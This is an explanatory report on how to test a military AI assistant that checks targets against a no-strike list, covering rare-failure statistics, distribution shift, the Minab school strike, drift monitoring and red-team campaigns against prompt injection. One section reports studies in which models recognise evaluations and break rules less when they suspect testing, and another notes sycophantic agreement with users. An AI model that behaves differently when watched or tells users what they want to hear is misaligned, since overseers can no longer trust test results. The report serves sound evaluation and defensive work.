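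For very short replies, evaluators may not need to sample. If the assistant could fail only in the two ways in the table, an evaluator who could see its output probabilities would add 0.00008 and 0.00002 to get its probability of failure. Evaluators need to sample when the assistant explains itself or writes out its reasoning before it answers, because there are too many possible replies to list. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, and only models that answer without such reasoning.

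### How accurate the estimates are

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request. Most agreed well, but plain sampling is itself imprecise for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000 replies, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. The researchers also excluded any request whose 10,000 replies contained no failure. The check therefore does not test estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the query risk of 5 in a trillion that they report for Phi-4 on one request.

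The method did less well when another group reran it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per estimate. The average estimates differed from the plain-sampling results by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and harassment, and 129% for illegal goods. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which had errors of 14% to 26% on the same tasks. But even the least accurate estimate was only 2.3 times the reference value. That is close enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 400 from one of 1 in 400,000, though not to decide a case close to the limit.

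Their own method draws every token from the real model. It starts many replies at once, pauses every few tokens and groups the unfinished replies by how close they seem to a failure. It then makes extra copies of those that seem closest and drops some of the others. The method splits a copied reply's weight among the copies, so a reply with a weight of 0.01 might become ten with a weight of 0.001 each. The estimate is the sum of the failing replies' weights at the end.

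This lets evaluators reuse the replies if the definition of a failure later changes. On a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling. The reused importance-sampling estimate was then 58% too low, while versions of their own method were off by 1% to 14%. A command could easily make such a change, for example by deciding after the test that "unrestricted, but verify before use" also counts as a critical failure. Evaluators using importance sampling would then have to build a new altered model and start again.

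*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests importance sampling on much rarer events. Its main event is the appearance of a particular word in the model's output. The probability of this is easy to calculate accurately, because every ordinary run gives the word's probability at each step, whether or not the word appears. The estimates could therefore be checked down to one in a billion. Measuring a probability that small to within 10% would take about 100 billion plain samples.

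For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, each estimate needed only 128 samples from GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, once the altered version was trained. On average, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value. This is impressive because these events are rarer than the no-strike assistant's limit of 4.2 in 10 million. But it is much easier to push a model toward a known word than toward every way of wrongly clearing a hospital for a strike, and the largest model in the study had only 2.6 billion parameters.

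### A failure the altered model hides

In real use, nobody knows the right answer, and an estimate can look precise when it is badly wrong. Suppose the assistant can fail on the Tarvin question in a third way, by replying that the hospital has closed and the site is now unrestricted. The real model does this 3 times in 10,000, which brings the true query risk to 0.0004. The alteration happens to make this reply less common, so the altered model gives it only once in 100,000 times.

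In 99 of 100 runs of 1,000 replies, the third failure never appears, and the estimate is about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. In the remaining run it appears once, with a weight of 30, and the estimate is about 0.03. The average over all the runs equals the true value, 0.0004, as it should in theory, but an evaluator normally does only one run.

In the 99 wrong runs, the evaluator sees no sign of the error because the observed weights are small and steady. Yang and colleagues use the spread of the weights to guide training of their altered model, but acknowledge that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

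Evaluators can limit every weight to 2 by drawing half of the replies from the real model, so that no single reply can distort the estimate much. But if the alteration suppresses a kind of failure, only the replies from the real model are likely to reveal it. To have a 95% chance of seeing an unsuspected failure that occurs 4.2 times in 10 million replies, evaluators would need about 7 million replies from the real model, as many as in plain sampling.

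An importance-sampling estimate comes with no limit on how often the method is wrong, so it is not a confidence bound. Its accuracy depends on how well the altered model covers the real model's failures, which evaluators can't check without finding those failures some other way.

### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

Estimates that need fewer replies make it possible to compare many wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 313 harmful requests. Grok-3 refused for four of them, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. At 500 replies per rewording, the estimates took about 3.9 million replies per model, compared with 77 million for plain sampling at 10,000 replies per rewording.

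Rewording often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For a request about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

The highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to be too high, so for 100 requests the researchers also drew 100 fresh replies from the real models to the original wording and to the worst rewording.

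| Model | Requests with a harmful reply in 100, original wording | Same, worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The fresh replies confirm that the effect is large, though some of it may come from changes in meaning. In one original request, the user admits wanting to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewording omits the trick and asks how to proceed legally, so a model has less reason to refuse. Refusals may also depend more on tone than a search for a hospital's name does. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to assume that a risk measured on one wording applies to its paraphrases.

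Angell and colleagues also used the estimates to predict the risk of new queries. If F is the share of tested queries with a query risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a higher risk is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1 in 1,000 tested queries has a query risk above 10%, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 queries also exceeds 10% is 63%.

The researchers computed F from a random 30% of the rewordings, and it predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also can't predict a query worse than any in the test, because F is 1 for such a query, which makes the predicted chance zero.

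### Forecasting the worst query

To look beyond the tested queries, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. They first turn each query risk p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural ones. The score rises with the risk, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. The researchers then rank the tested queries by score and fit a straight line to the ten highest:

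score of the top 1-in-n query = c + d log n

Here the top 1-in-n query has a risk that only 1 in n queries reach or exceed, and c and d are the line's intercept and slope. Extending the line to a larger n gives the forecast.

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query fails with probability 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query with probability 0.001. Their scores are −2.22 and −1.93, so the score rises by 0.29 each time n grows tenfold.

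| Query | Score | Query risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.001 | Measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | −1.65 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | −1.36 | 0.02 | Forecast |

The worst query in 100,000 should therefore fail about 2% of the time. If the same figures held for the no-strike assistant, the worst of its 24,000 queries in a year would fail about 1% of the time.

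The command could reject this assistant without the forecast. If 1 query in 100 has a query risk of at least 0.0001, those queries alone produce a failure rate of at least 1 in a million, more than twice the limit.

The straight line has some basis in theory. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three known distributions, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the straight line by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, then tested whether it fit.

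For the main test, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used the models' output probabilities to measure how likely several Claude models were to answer each query with one particular harmful sentence. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The forecast's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some of its misses were very large. Tests with 1,000 queries had smaller errors than tests with 100, but their average error was still at least a factor of 16.

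A single sentence is only one of many possible harmful replies, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 replies per query, the lowest risk the test could detect was 1%, so it could not measure very rare failures.

An official who relied on such a forecast would have about a one-in-three chance of underestimating how dangerous the worst query was. Jones and colleagues do not give a margin of error for individual forecasts, so the official wouldn't know how far off the forecast might be. They also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones.

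The forecast can fail even when that assumption holds. Suppose evaluators test 300 queries from the assistant's original Tarvin traffic. The chance that none of them mentions the old barracks is 74%. If none does, the ten highest scores will all be the same, because about 30 queries will use the abbreviated wording, with a query risk of 0.001. The forecast will then stay at 0.001 however many queries the planners send, although the true worst case is 0.5. Extrapolation works when the rarest queries are more extreme versions of those in the test, but the barracks query fails for a different reason. The assistant doesn't know that the hospital has moved there.

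### Lower bounds that are always valid

Nazeri and colleagues, who also apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to single prompts, calculate a lower limit on query risk that doesn't depend on luck in sampling. They treat the possible replies to a prompt as a tree. Each branch is a choice of next token, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program searches the tree for harmful replies and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The program can miss harmful replies but never counts one twice, so the total can't be higher than the true query risk.

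In the Tarvin example with three kinds of failure, a search that found the first two would prove that the query risk is at least 0.0001. Also finding the reply about the closed hospital would raise the bound to the true value of 0.0004. The program uses the model's internal signals to decide which branches to explore first. If those signals are a bad guide, the bound will be lower than it could be but still true.

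The search's lower bounds can be extremely loose. In one test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search proved a query risk of at least 4 in 10 million, while plain sampling could not rule out a risk of zero. The upper confidence bound from plain sampling was 5%, about 100,000 times as high as the bound from the search. In a test on a larger Llama model, 10% of the plain samples were harmful, giving a lower confidence limit of 2.7%, but the search proved a risk of only about 6 in 10 quadrillion. Both tests had a budget of only 1,000 tokens, and a longer search could raise the bounds but not lower them.

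The guarantee also depends on what counts as harmful. In most of the tests, a reply counted as harmful if it contained a word from a list, even if the model was warning against what the word named. Once a partial reply counts as harmful, later text can't change that. This rule suits the no-strike assistant, because a planner may stop reading after "unrestricted".

A lower bound on the failure rate can justify refusing certification. The barracks wording makes up 0.1% of the Tarvin queries, so a query risk of 0.00042 on that wording would be enough to reach the permitted failure rate of 4.2 in 10 million. If a search proved that the risk was higher, the assistant would fail its requirement however well it handled the other queries. The official would only have to trust the list of failures and the 0.1% share.

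No lower bound on the failure rate can justify an approval, because the true rate could be much higher. A lower bound of 6 in 10 quadrillion, for example, is compatible with a model that fails one time in ten. To approve the assistant, the official needs an upper bound, which has to account for all the replies that the search never reached.

### From one query to all queries

Evaluators would need a large sample of queries even if they could measure each query's risk exactly. Suppose two assistants both have a failure rate of 4.2 in 10 million. The first has this query risk on every query, while the second always fails on one wording in 2.4 million and never fails on the rest. If evaluators measured the query risk exactly on 10,000 random queries, they would get the right failure rate for the first assistant but would have a 99.6% chance of finding a failure rate of zero for the second.

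Importance sampling over replies reduces only the uncertainty from the model's random sampling. If a developer turns random sampling off, the only uncertainty left is about which queries planners will send.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study this second kind of uncertainty. They estimate how often a random input makes a model produce a particular token when its output isn't randomly sampled, at rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that search for such inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. A method that uses the model's internal signals avoids this but tends to overestimate the rate. Parulekar and Liu point out that an auditor looking for catastrophic risks may prefer such a method, because an underestimate is more dangerous than a false alarm.

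That is sensible advice for a no-strike list too, but a method that tends to overestimate can still produce an estimate that is too low. The experiments used very small models, with one to four layers, and artificial inputs drawn from a known distribution. These search methods need the exact probability of each input to calculate the weights, and nobody can specify the exact probability that a planner will type "the old barracks on Mill Road".

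### Getting access to the model

Evaluators can count failures from the assistant's replies alone. The other methods need either the vendor's help or a model the command can run on its own computers.

| Method | What it produces | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures | Confidence bound on the failure rate | Replies |
| Importance sampling | Estimate of query risk | Output probabilities and the ability to alter the model |
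| Liu and colleagues' method, simplest version | Estimate of query risk | Ability to continue an unfinished reply |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Forecast of the worst query | Output probabilities, or many replies per query |
| Nazeri and colleagues' search | Lower bound on query risk | Output probabilities and internal signals |

Vendors may withhold this access, since anyone who can alter a model can also remove its safeguards. The version of Liu and colleagues' method that needs the least access had errors of 32% to 61% on Llama-3.1-8B, two to three times those of the version that uses internal signals. A vendor could offer to run the analysis itself, but the military set up independent testing to avoid this. The command would do better to require access in the contract before it buys the assistant, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

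With that access, evaluators could use the estimates to decide whether the long test is worth running. They might estimate the query risk for 1,000 random queries from the planners' records. If the average were 1 in 100,000, the assistant would be about 24 times over its limit, and they could send it back to the engineers with a list of the worst wordings. If the average were one in a billion, they would still have to run the 7.15 million queries.

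## Changes of context between test and field

A test of 7.15 million queries without a failure bounds the failure rate only for the traffic that the evaluators sampled. If the context changes, for example when the assistant switches to a month-old copy of the list, the bound no longer applies and the assistant may fail far more often.

Maven, the US military's targeting platform, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times. Evaluators who tested its image recognition only on clear days would have greatly overestimated its accuracy.

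The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that models are sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalize from particular tests, but it leaves generative AI to later editions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns of "unknown performance in untested scenarios" but excludes decision aids that do not physically act. Neither guidebook nor DoD Manual 5000.101 gives detailed procedures for a tool like the no-strike assistant.

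### Two corrections to a bound

Let p(x) be the share of test queries of kind x, f(x) the share in the field, and q(x) the query risk. The test bounds Σ p(x) q(x), but the command needs to know Σ f(x) q(x). If no kind of query is more than w times as common in the field as in the test, then f(x) ≤ w p(x) for every x, and so:

Σ f(x) q(x) ≤ w Σ p(x) q(x)

With w = 10, a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 1,000. To meet the original requirement despite a tenfold shift, the evaluators would need 71.5 million clean queries.

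The corrected limit is often close to the actual failure rate when the kind of query that becomes more common is also the riskiest. In the Tarvin example, old maps made the barracks wording 100 times as common. The correction turns the original failure rate of 0.0689% into a limit of 6.9%, and the actual rate after the shift was about 5%.

No value of w works for a kind of query that was missing from the test, because p(x) is then zero. If a share ε of field queries is of such kinds, the evaluators have to allow for the assistant failing on all of them:

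failure rate in the field ≤ w × (bound from the test) + ε

If 1% of field queries are unlike anything in the test, the field bound can't fall below 1%, however many queries the evaluators run. With w = 10 and a test bound of 1 in 10,000, the field bound is 1.1%. The command could meet the requirement of 4.2 in 10 million only if at most one field query in 2.4 million were unlike anything in the test.

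The command can reduce ε by having the software answer "check by hand" whenever a query falls outside the operating envelope. If the software detects 99% of such queries, the 1% shrinks to 1 in 10,000, which is still about 240 times the limit.

Evaluators can avoid guessing w by testing each kind of query separately. Suppose they define five kinds and run 3,000 queries of each without a failure. To be 95% confident in all five bounds at once, they allow each a 1% chance of error, which bounds the failure rate for each kind at ln(100)/3,000, or 0.15%. That bound holds for every mix of the five. A single test of 15,000 queries without a failure would give a bound of 0.02% for the original mix, but 0.2% after a tenfold shift. Separate tests are therefore better when the command expects to deploy somewhere new. The mix within each kind can still change, so the kinds need to be narrow.

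### Listing the contexts

To decide which kinds to test, evaluators list the *factors* that could affect the assistant's replies and choose a few *levels* of each. *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (O'Brien, 2025) provides tables of factors for military systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, warns that even a simple system of this kind has too many factors to test them all, so evaluators must choose based on the expected conditions and their own resources. For the no-strike assistant, ten factors with four levels each would be reasonable.

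| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the list copy | Current | One day | One week | One month |
| Message length | A few words | A sentence | A paragraph | A pasted radio log |
| Retrieved documents | None | Relevant | Obsolete | Contradictory |
| Conversation history | None | Same site | Another site in the same town | Planner has said the site is clear |
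| Planner's workload | Low | Typical | High | Extremely high |
| Network | Normal | Slow | Drops out mid-reply | Offline |
| Language | English | English with local names | Mixed | Another language |
| How the planner identifies the site | Current name | Map reference | Description | Former use |
| Spelling | Correct | One error | Several errors | Unit shorthand |
| Type of site | Hospital | School | Place of worship | Monument |

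A script alone can't test some of these factors. Workload changes what planners type and how carefully they read the reply, so evaluators have to observe real planners under pressure. They can then reuse those planners' messages in automated tests.

The conversation history matters because developers often train models on human ratings, which can teach the models to agree with the user. O'Brien recommends including questions that contain a false statement, so that a correct reply must contradict the user. For example, a planner might write, "The Tarvin hospital closed last year, so the site is clear, right?" Deliberate deception by an enemy needs a separate test.

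O'Brien also suggests testing pairs of queries that differ in one factor, such as a typing error in one of them. Because both queries concern the same site, a difference in the results is more likely to come from the error than from the site. Evaluators should clear the conversation between trials so that earlier queries can't affect later ones, unless conversation history is the factor under test.

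### Testing combinations

Ten factors with four levels each make 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. A thousand copies of the assistant could answer one query for each combination in under an hour. But someone would also have to write a realistic context for each combination and check the correct reply, which would take almost nine working years at one minute per combination.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces this work by covering every pair of levels instead of every full combination. There are 45 pairs of factors with 16 pairs of levels each, for a total of 720 pairs of levels. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of these pairs. Covering all 720 takes at least 16 tests, and standard software can usually do it in about 30. A common method adds tests one at a time, choosing whichever covers the most remaining pairs.

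Pairwise tests leave out most combinations of three factors. There are 7,680 such combinations and each test covers 120, so 30 tests can cover at most 3,600, or 47%. The assistant might fail only when the list is a month old, the planner refers to a building by its former use and the retrieved documents contradict each other, and 30 pairwise tests would probably miss that combination. Covering every combination of three factors takes at least 64 tests, and more in practice.

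The case for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology examined failures in several programs and found that one or two factors triggered most of them, and that none needed more than six. A language model may not follow this pattern, and it may fail only some of the time on a combination that triggers the fault. If contradictory documents and a long message together cause a failure in 4% of replies, evaluators need to test that pair 74 times to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing every pair that often takes at least 1,184 queries, which is still manageable.

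With repeated tests, evaluators can also use a *designed experiment* to measure how much each factor matters. They vary several factors together, in a balanced pattern, and compare average results. Suppose the assistant fails in 0.1% of replies to short messages with consistent documents, 0.2% if only the message is long, 0.3% if only the documents conflict, and 4% if the message is long and the documents conflict. Evaluators who changed one factor at a time would never test that last combination, and would predict a rate of 0.4% for it by adding the two separate increases.

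A pairwise test gives a month-old list about as much weight as a current one, so evaluators still have to weight each result by its context's share of real traffic. They can estimate that share by labeling a random sample of the planners' records with the same factors as the test.

### Setting a threshold for answers

The assistant can also refuse to answer when it is unsure. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for deciding how sure it has to be. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that needs only the model's replies. The software might draw several replies to one query and score how closely they agree. The planner gets the answer if the score is above a threshold, and "check by hand" otherwise.

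To set the threshold, evaluators run n queries with known answers and count the critical failures that would still reach a planner. They then choose the lowest threshold at which

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk that the command accepts. The table gives an invented example with 4,999 queries about listed sites and α at 1 in 1,000.

| Threshold | Replies turned into "check by hand" | Critical failures left | (failures + 1) / 5,000 |
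|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 31 | 0.64% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 9 | 0.20% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 4 | 0.10% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 1 | 0.04% |

The evaluators would choose 0.9. If the same share of all queries is checked by hand, the assistant can only just meet the command's target of 80% definite, correct answers.

The guarantee assumes that test and field queries are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the n test queries and the next field query is equally likely. The field query is then no more likely to be a failure than any test query, and the extra 1 in the formula allows for it being a failure. On average, the risk from the next query is at most α. This is weaker than a 95% confidence bound because an unlucky set of test queries can produce a threshold that is too low.

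Even with no failures, 1/(n + 1) must be at most α, so meeting the command's requirement would take about 2.4 million test queries. To make the threshold more stable, Pang and colleagues group queries into batches, and n in their formula is the number of batches rather than queries. With ten queries per batch, meeting the requirement would take about 24 million queries.

If the field differs from the test, the queries are not exchangeable, but the corrections for shift still apply. A guarantee of α becomes wα + ε, so a tenfold shift weakens a guarantee of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If evaluators can't put a bound on the shift, they have no guarantee. Raising the threshold can still reduce the number of wrong answers that reach planners and never increases it, so the method is useful as a safeguard even without a guarantee.

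Comparing repeated replies catches inconsistent errors better than consistent ones. The assistant wrongly clears the old barracks in half of its replies, so repeated replies would often disagree, and the software would usually send the planner to check by hand. If the assistant cleared the barracks every time, the replies would agree and the software would not flag the error.

### Models that recognize a test

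The corrections for shift also assume that the model has the same query risk in the test as in the field. This may be false if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If one of each were picked at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human raters.

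Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that greater awareness of being tested made the OpenAI models they studied break rules in secret less often. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Apollo had examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report*, published that month, also found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

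These studies are about deception and rule-breaking, and it is unclear how far they apply to looking up a hospital. A model that doesn't know the hospital has moved won't find out by noticing that it is being tested. But it might become more cautious and answer "check by hand" more often than it would in the field, which would make it look safer than it is.

The best defense is to make test inputs the same as real ones. Evaluators can replay the planners' own queries through the fielded software, with the original dates, conversation history and retrieved documents. Because the model handles each conversation separately, running millions of them won't reveal that it is being tested, but an empty history or an invented unit name might.

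Evaluators can check how realistic a test is by mixing equal numbers of real and test inputs and asking people and other models to tell them apart. If the best possible guesser is right 50.5% of the time, the two sets differ by 1%, and a model could use that difference to hide a failure rate of up to 1%. The test is unrealistic if any guesser succeeds, but it may also be unrealistic if they all fail, because the model under test might notice something they missed. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that the test is realistic.

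### The Minab school strike

Outdated data can cause a disaster even when the software works as designed. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that it killed at least 123 children.

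The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A satellite-image analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that it had been walled off since 2015 and had separate entrances by early 2016. But Just Security recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target, and a preliminary US inquiry blamed this outdated information.

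One analyst had noticed the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times report, says the analyst recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

Accounts differ on how much AI contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who maintained the target list. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while this target was a fixed site that probably came from a list built up over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school.

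Torpey summarizes a different account, which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg in September. They said that some staff had relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, the version of the targeting platform built by the software company Palantir. Staff entered the Minab site into the system with other candidate targets, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. It is unclear why some users expected Maven to flag outdated records. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

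Both accounts begin with the same outdated record, but they differ on whether the software made people less likely to question the record. Maven could have had that effect even if it did exactly what its designers intended.

The role of language models is also uncertain. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in choosing this target.

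The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported in July that, according to three sources, leaders had not yet ordered the usual intelligence review. It is unclear whether anyone requested a computer comparison of old and new images or carried out target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence. A United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target.

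The no-strike assistant could produce the same kind of error while passing every test. A reply counts as a critical failure only if the site is on the list, so if a school is missing from it, "unrestricted" counts as correct. Suppose 1 in 200 protected places is missing, and planners ask about the missing places as often as the listed ones. An assistant that never misreads the list would still clear a protected place in 1 of every 200 queries about protected places, which is 12,000 times the permitted rate.

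The command therefore needs a separate requirement for the list. Evaluators could draw 300 protected places at random from an independent source, such as recent maps or health ministry records, and check whether each is on the list. If all 300 are, they can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the places in that source are missing. To show with the same confidence that no more than 4.2 in 10 million are missing, they would need to check about 7 million places, far more than most theaters contain. The assistant should at least give the date when someone last verified the site, and answer "check by hand" if that was too long ago. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features that look for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and Torpey reports that the features have already caught some.

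### Watching for drift

*Drift* is a change over time in the queries, the data or the replies. Changes in the queries are the easiest to detect because detecting them doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Software can record message length, language, the age of the list and the share of places it can't match to a known name, and raise an alarm when any of these moves outside its usual range.

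For example, if 0.1% of the 66 daily queries about listed sites use the barracks wording, and queries are independent, three or more of these will arrive on the same day about once in 60 years. If old maps raise the share to 10%, that will happen on 96% of days, so an alarm set at three would usually go off on the first day. Real queries cluster, so there would be more false alarms than this calculation suggests. The alarm also requires someone to have thought of counting references to former uses.

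Waiting for the failures themselves takes much longer. The table gives the average wait until reviewers find the first critical failure, if they check either every reply about a listed site or a random 5% of those replies, and recognize every failure in the replies they check.

| Failure rate | Failures a year | Average wait, all replies checked | Average wait, 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 in 10 million | 0.01 | 100 years | 2,000 years |
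| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24 | 4 years | 83 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.4 | 5 months | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 15 days | 10 months |

If reviewers check 5% of replies, an average of 20 critical failures will occur by the time they find one, whatever the failure rate. A year without a reported failure is therefore poor evidence that the assistant is safe. If its failure rate rose to ten times the permitted level, the command would have to check every reply for 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

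The command can find some problems sooner by sending known queries through the live system. At one cent each, a thousand a night would cost about $10 and quickly reveal a broken connection to the list or a model that had become much worse. O'Brien points out that evaluators can reuse a test design this way to track a system over time, including after vendor updates. These queries won't reveal new wordings or places missing from the list, so people also have to check real replies. They should start with "unrestricted" replies about places that planners intend to strike, and use recent information from outside the assistant's own data.

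Those checks require staff. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". According to Torpey, the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, went from ten people to one. Nobody from any of the teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

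## Adversarial inputs and what red teams can show

The no-strike assistant's limit of 4.2 in 10 million applies to its average failure rate over the planners' normal queries. The limit doesn't hold against an enemy, who will search for one input that makes the assistant clear a hospital for attack and then reuse that input. A test built on ordinary traffic also contains no hostile text, so the corrections for a change of context have to allow for the assistant failing on all such text.

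To find out more, evaluators need a *red team*, a group that the system's owner authorizes to act as the adversary.

### How attempts add up

Suppose each hostile input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 = 63%

An attacker who learns from each attempt needs fewer of them. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate inputs works, an attacker who picks at random every time needs 1,000 attempts on average. An attacker who never repeats a failed input needs about 500 on average and never more than 1,000. If the replies also show which failures came close, the search is even shorter.

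Some vendors now publish results for repeated attack attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The table gives the attacker's chance of success, measured with attacks collected in an earlier public competition. The last column is calculated from the first.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
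|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Attackers succeed much more often with fifteen attempts than with one, but less often than the formula predicts. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one keep failing. The formula is accurate when every attempt has the same chance of success, but its estimate is too high when evaluators use a success rate averaged over easy and hard situations.

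An average success rate can also hide a serious weakness, because an enemy would concentrate on the scenarios where attacks succeed most often. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

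### Describing the attacker

Before the red team starts, evaluators write a *threat model*, a description of the attacker whom the test will imitate. It states what the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the attacker gets. It also names the points of entry. For the no-strike assistant, these are the text that operators type, the documents that the software retrieves and, if the command connects them, intercepted messages and sensor reports. Two possible attackers are:

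| | Outsider | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Point of entry | Local reports that the assistant retrieves | The question box |
| Knowledge | Planners use an AI assistant | The model, its standing instructions and the format of the list |
| Feedback | None | Every reply |
| Attempts | 20 reports | 10,000 queries |

Evaluators also have to define a successful attack. The outsider succeeds when an ordinary planner's query gets a wrong clearance in reply. A false reply on the insider's own screen does less harm, unless the software passes it to other people as a completed check.

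The numbers in such a table are judgments about an enemy, which intelligence staff are better placed to make than the vendor. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the department give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, which could include models of the adversary. If every program wrote its own threat model, a program manager could make a product look stronger than it is by assuming a weak enemy.

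### Running the campaigns

The unit of observation in a red-team test is the *campaign*, in which one attacker or team starts fresh and works until it succeeds or uses up its allowance. The attacker learns from earlier attempts, so attempts within a campaign are not independent, and a campaign of 10,000 queries counts as one observation.

Campaigns should also be independent. The teams should not share notes, and they should have different backgrounds and tools. If ten teams run 20 campaigns each, and all of a team's campaigns succeed or fail together, the 200 campaigns count as only ten, as with paraphrases of one scenario. Software can run thousands of campaigns cheaply, but if they all search in the same way, they are not independent either.

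The teams need to attack the version the command will field, including its filters and its connection to the list. When an attack works, evaluators should repeat it, perhaps 20 times, to see how reliable it is. A repeatable success proves that the failure exists, regardless of the other test results.

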